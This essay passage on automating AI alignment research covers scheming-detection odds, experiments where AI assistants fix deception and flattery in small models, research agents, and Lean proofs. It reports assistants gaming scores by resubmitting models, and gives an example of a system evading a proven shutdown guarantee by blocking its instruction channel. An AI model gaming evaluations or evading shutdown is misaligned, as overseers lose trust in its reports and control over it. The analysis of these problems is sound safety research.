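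One plan is for each generation of AI to help assess the next, much as the assistant A[n] would help the human H assess A[n+1]. People then combine many results into one estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming. Even if every result is correct, the estimate can be wrong if people treat results that share evidence as independent. Suppose H starts with even odds and gets ten papers, each of which favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is one in three.

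Papers by copies of one model are likely to share assumptions in this way. Bowkis and colleagues say that amplification and debate have no satisfactory way to combine such linked, uncertain answers. Both methods also assume that a person can judge each small question correctly. Splitting the work still helps if the small questions are easier to judge than the large one, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

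Science usually recovers from this sort of mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may not recover in the same way, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before they find the mistake. Human researchers face the same problem, so it is a reason to prefer them only if their mistakes are easier to find. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to think they are, but haven't measured the difference.

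They propose ways to measure it, such as giving assistants research problems that people solved after the assistants' training data ends, then checking whether reviewers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Agent foundations has few suitable problems. Researchers could hide the proof of a theorem about logical induction and ask for a new one. But they don't agree on whether the logical induction criterion is the right account of good reasoning, so they couldn't use that second question as a test.

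### Assistants with a score to improve

The most impressive results so far come from research that aims to improve a measured score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single GPU, and shared their results.

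Each method's score depended on three to five tests. For every test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third, its ordinary average is 53% but its geometric mean is zero. This meant the assistants couldn't do well by fixing a fault on only some of the tests. They also couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use a method that clearly damaged the small model's general ability.

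For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the assistants had never seen. The methods generally kept working on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The assistants beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the assistants, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the assistants' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

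Another experiment came close to a round of amplification. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had used the audit's results to guide its work, and the audit covered only faults people already knew about.

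Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, the assistant had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods they reported, but they warn that their assistants weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

These results support the early part of Carlsmith's plan. They are much weaker evidence about whether assistants could develop a theory of agency, which has no score to improve. The assistants also relied heavily on methods people had already tried. For flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach from earlier research. In a single trial without the survey of earlier work, they achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement on flattery, compared with 29.4% with it. Researchers in agent foundations have few tested methods to put in such a survey.

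### Assistants with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 work closer to a theorist's job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data has been given unfamiliar data. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and GPU time to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

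They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They had read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas resembled the researchers' own, but they gave up the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

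The agents' mistakes weren't hidden. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents tended to replace exciting claims with duller, better-supported ones. A copy of the model also reviewed each draft. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

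The model identified the work as poor even though it couldn't do better, but this gives H little support. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. H depends on a reviewer that also recognises a correct theory, and the experiment couldn't test for that.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better. Even success wouldn't fully answer the question about agent foundations, because the reviewers had spent months on the same problems and had their own answers, while nobody has such an answer to compare with a new theory of agency.

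### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the subject in which people can most easily trust work they couldn't have done. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems as ordinary written proofs. Even for mathematics, OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. H would have the same difficulty with any long argument from an assistant.

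In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten other problems in a form that removes most of this difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the solutions and then rewrote each argument in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The written proofs run to 249 pages. Lean lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no such gaps. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. That number would help in judging how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether these ten proofs are correct.

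Much of agent foundations consists of theorems, so this is more relevant to it than the work on flattery and deception. An assistant could try to turn Demski and colleagues' sketches about trust into complete proofs, or find out where they fail. H could then accept the proofs without trusting the assistant, even if it were scheming.

But Lean checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions. For example, an assistant might prove that a certain system always obeys an instruction to stop. If the proof defines "instruction" as a message that arrives through one particular channel, the system could block that channel and the theorem would still be true. Lean could also confirm that a program meets the logical induction criterion, but not that a reasoner who meets it deserves H's trust.

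This still makes H's job much smaller. A page of definitions is easier to study than 249 pages of proof, and H can ask other assistants for cases in which a definition is satisfied but something terrible happens. But the definitions may be the hardest part. MIRI's search for a shutdown formula failed, and not because it lacked people to check proofs. So far, AI has shown that it can prove theorems people have already stated, but it would be more useful here if it could find the right theorem to prove.

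### Who can still put theory first

Developers are already using AI to build AI without a finished theory of agency. Kirgis and colleagues cite a June 2026 post by Anthropic called *When AI Builds Itself*, and OpenAI's claim in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They note that OpenAI's 81-page report on the models doesn't mention this contribution, so outsiders can't easily judge how large it was. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Sonnet 5 shows that a model can also do part of its successor's alignment training. The ordering claim has therefore come too late as advice to finish the theory first.

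A precondition can still apply to a later step. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping automated alignment research safe or good. A developer could keep using assistants for experiments and proofs but refuse to hand over the rest until people had a tested way to judge conceptual work. That would require much less than a finished theory. It would still constrain developers, because one whose models are getting ahead of its reviewers has to slow down or accept work that nobody understands.

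People who work on agent foundations could use the time to prepare to evaluate the assistants' theories. They could write down what a definition of trust or corrigibility has to rule out, collect cases in which attractive definitions fail, and decide which predictions a theory should make about present models. This would be worth doing even if the assistants eventually wrote the whole theory.

Whether the theory arrives in time depends on how much assistants speed up work on it and work on dangerous systems. Suppose that people working alone would need ten years to find the theory but only four to build a system that is dangerous without it. They would have to hold back that system for six years. If assistants made both kinds of work five times faster, the theory would take two years and the system less than ten months, so the wait would shrink to about 14 months. If assistants still made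 work on the system five times faster but work on the theory only twice as fast, the theory would take five years, and developers would have to wait for more than four.

Carlsmith's case for slowing down, or "capability restraint", rests on this kind of reasoning. He doubts the world could manage a long global pause, which is one of his main reasons for wanting to automate alignment research. But he also thinks that rushing that research while AI is rapidly improving itself would be extremely dangerous, so he wants restraint as well as automation.

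There are reasons to expect the less favourable case. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, and they warn that more serious faults might appear only when a model has worked for days. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that developers can always measure capabilities in the end by something like revenue, while people can assess alignment only by their own fallible judgement. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Speeding up one without the other may also be difficult, if Ngo is right in *What just happened?* that the distinction between the two has lost most of its meaning.

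Leaving the theory to amplified assistants is a better plan for someone who can make others wait than for a single developer in a race. A government, or a group of developers acting together, could hold back the systems that need the theory while assistants work on it. A developer acting alone can hold back only its own systems, and its rivals may build a dangerous one before its assistants finish the theory.
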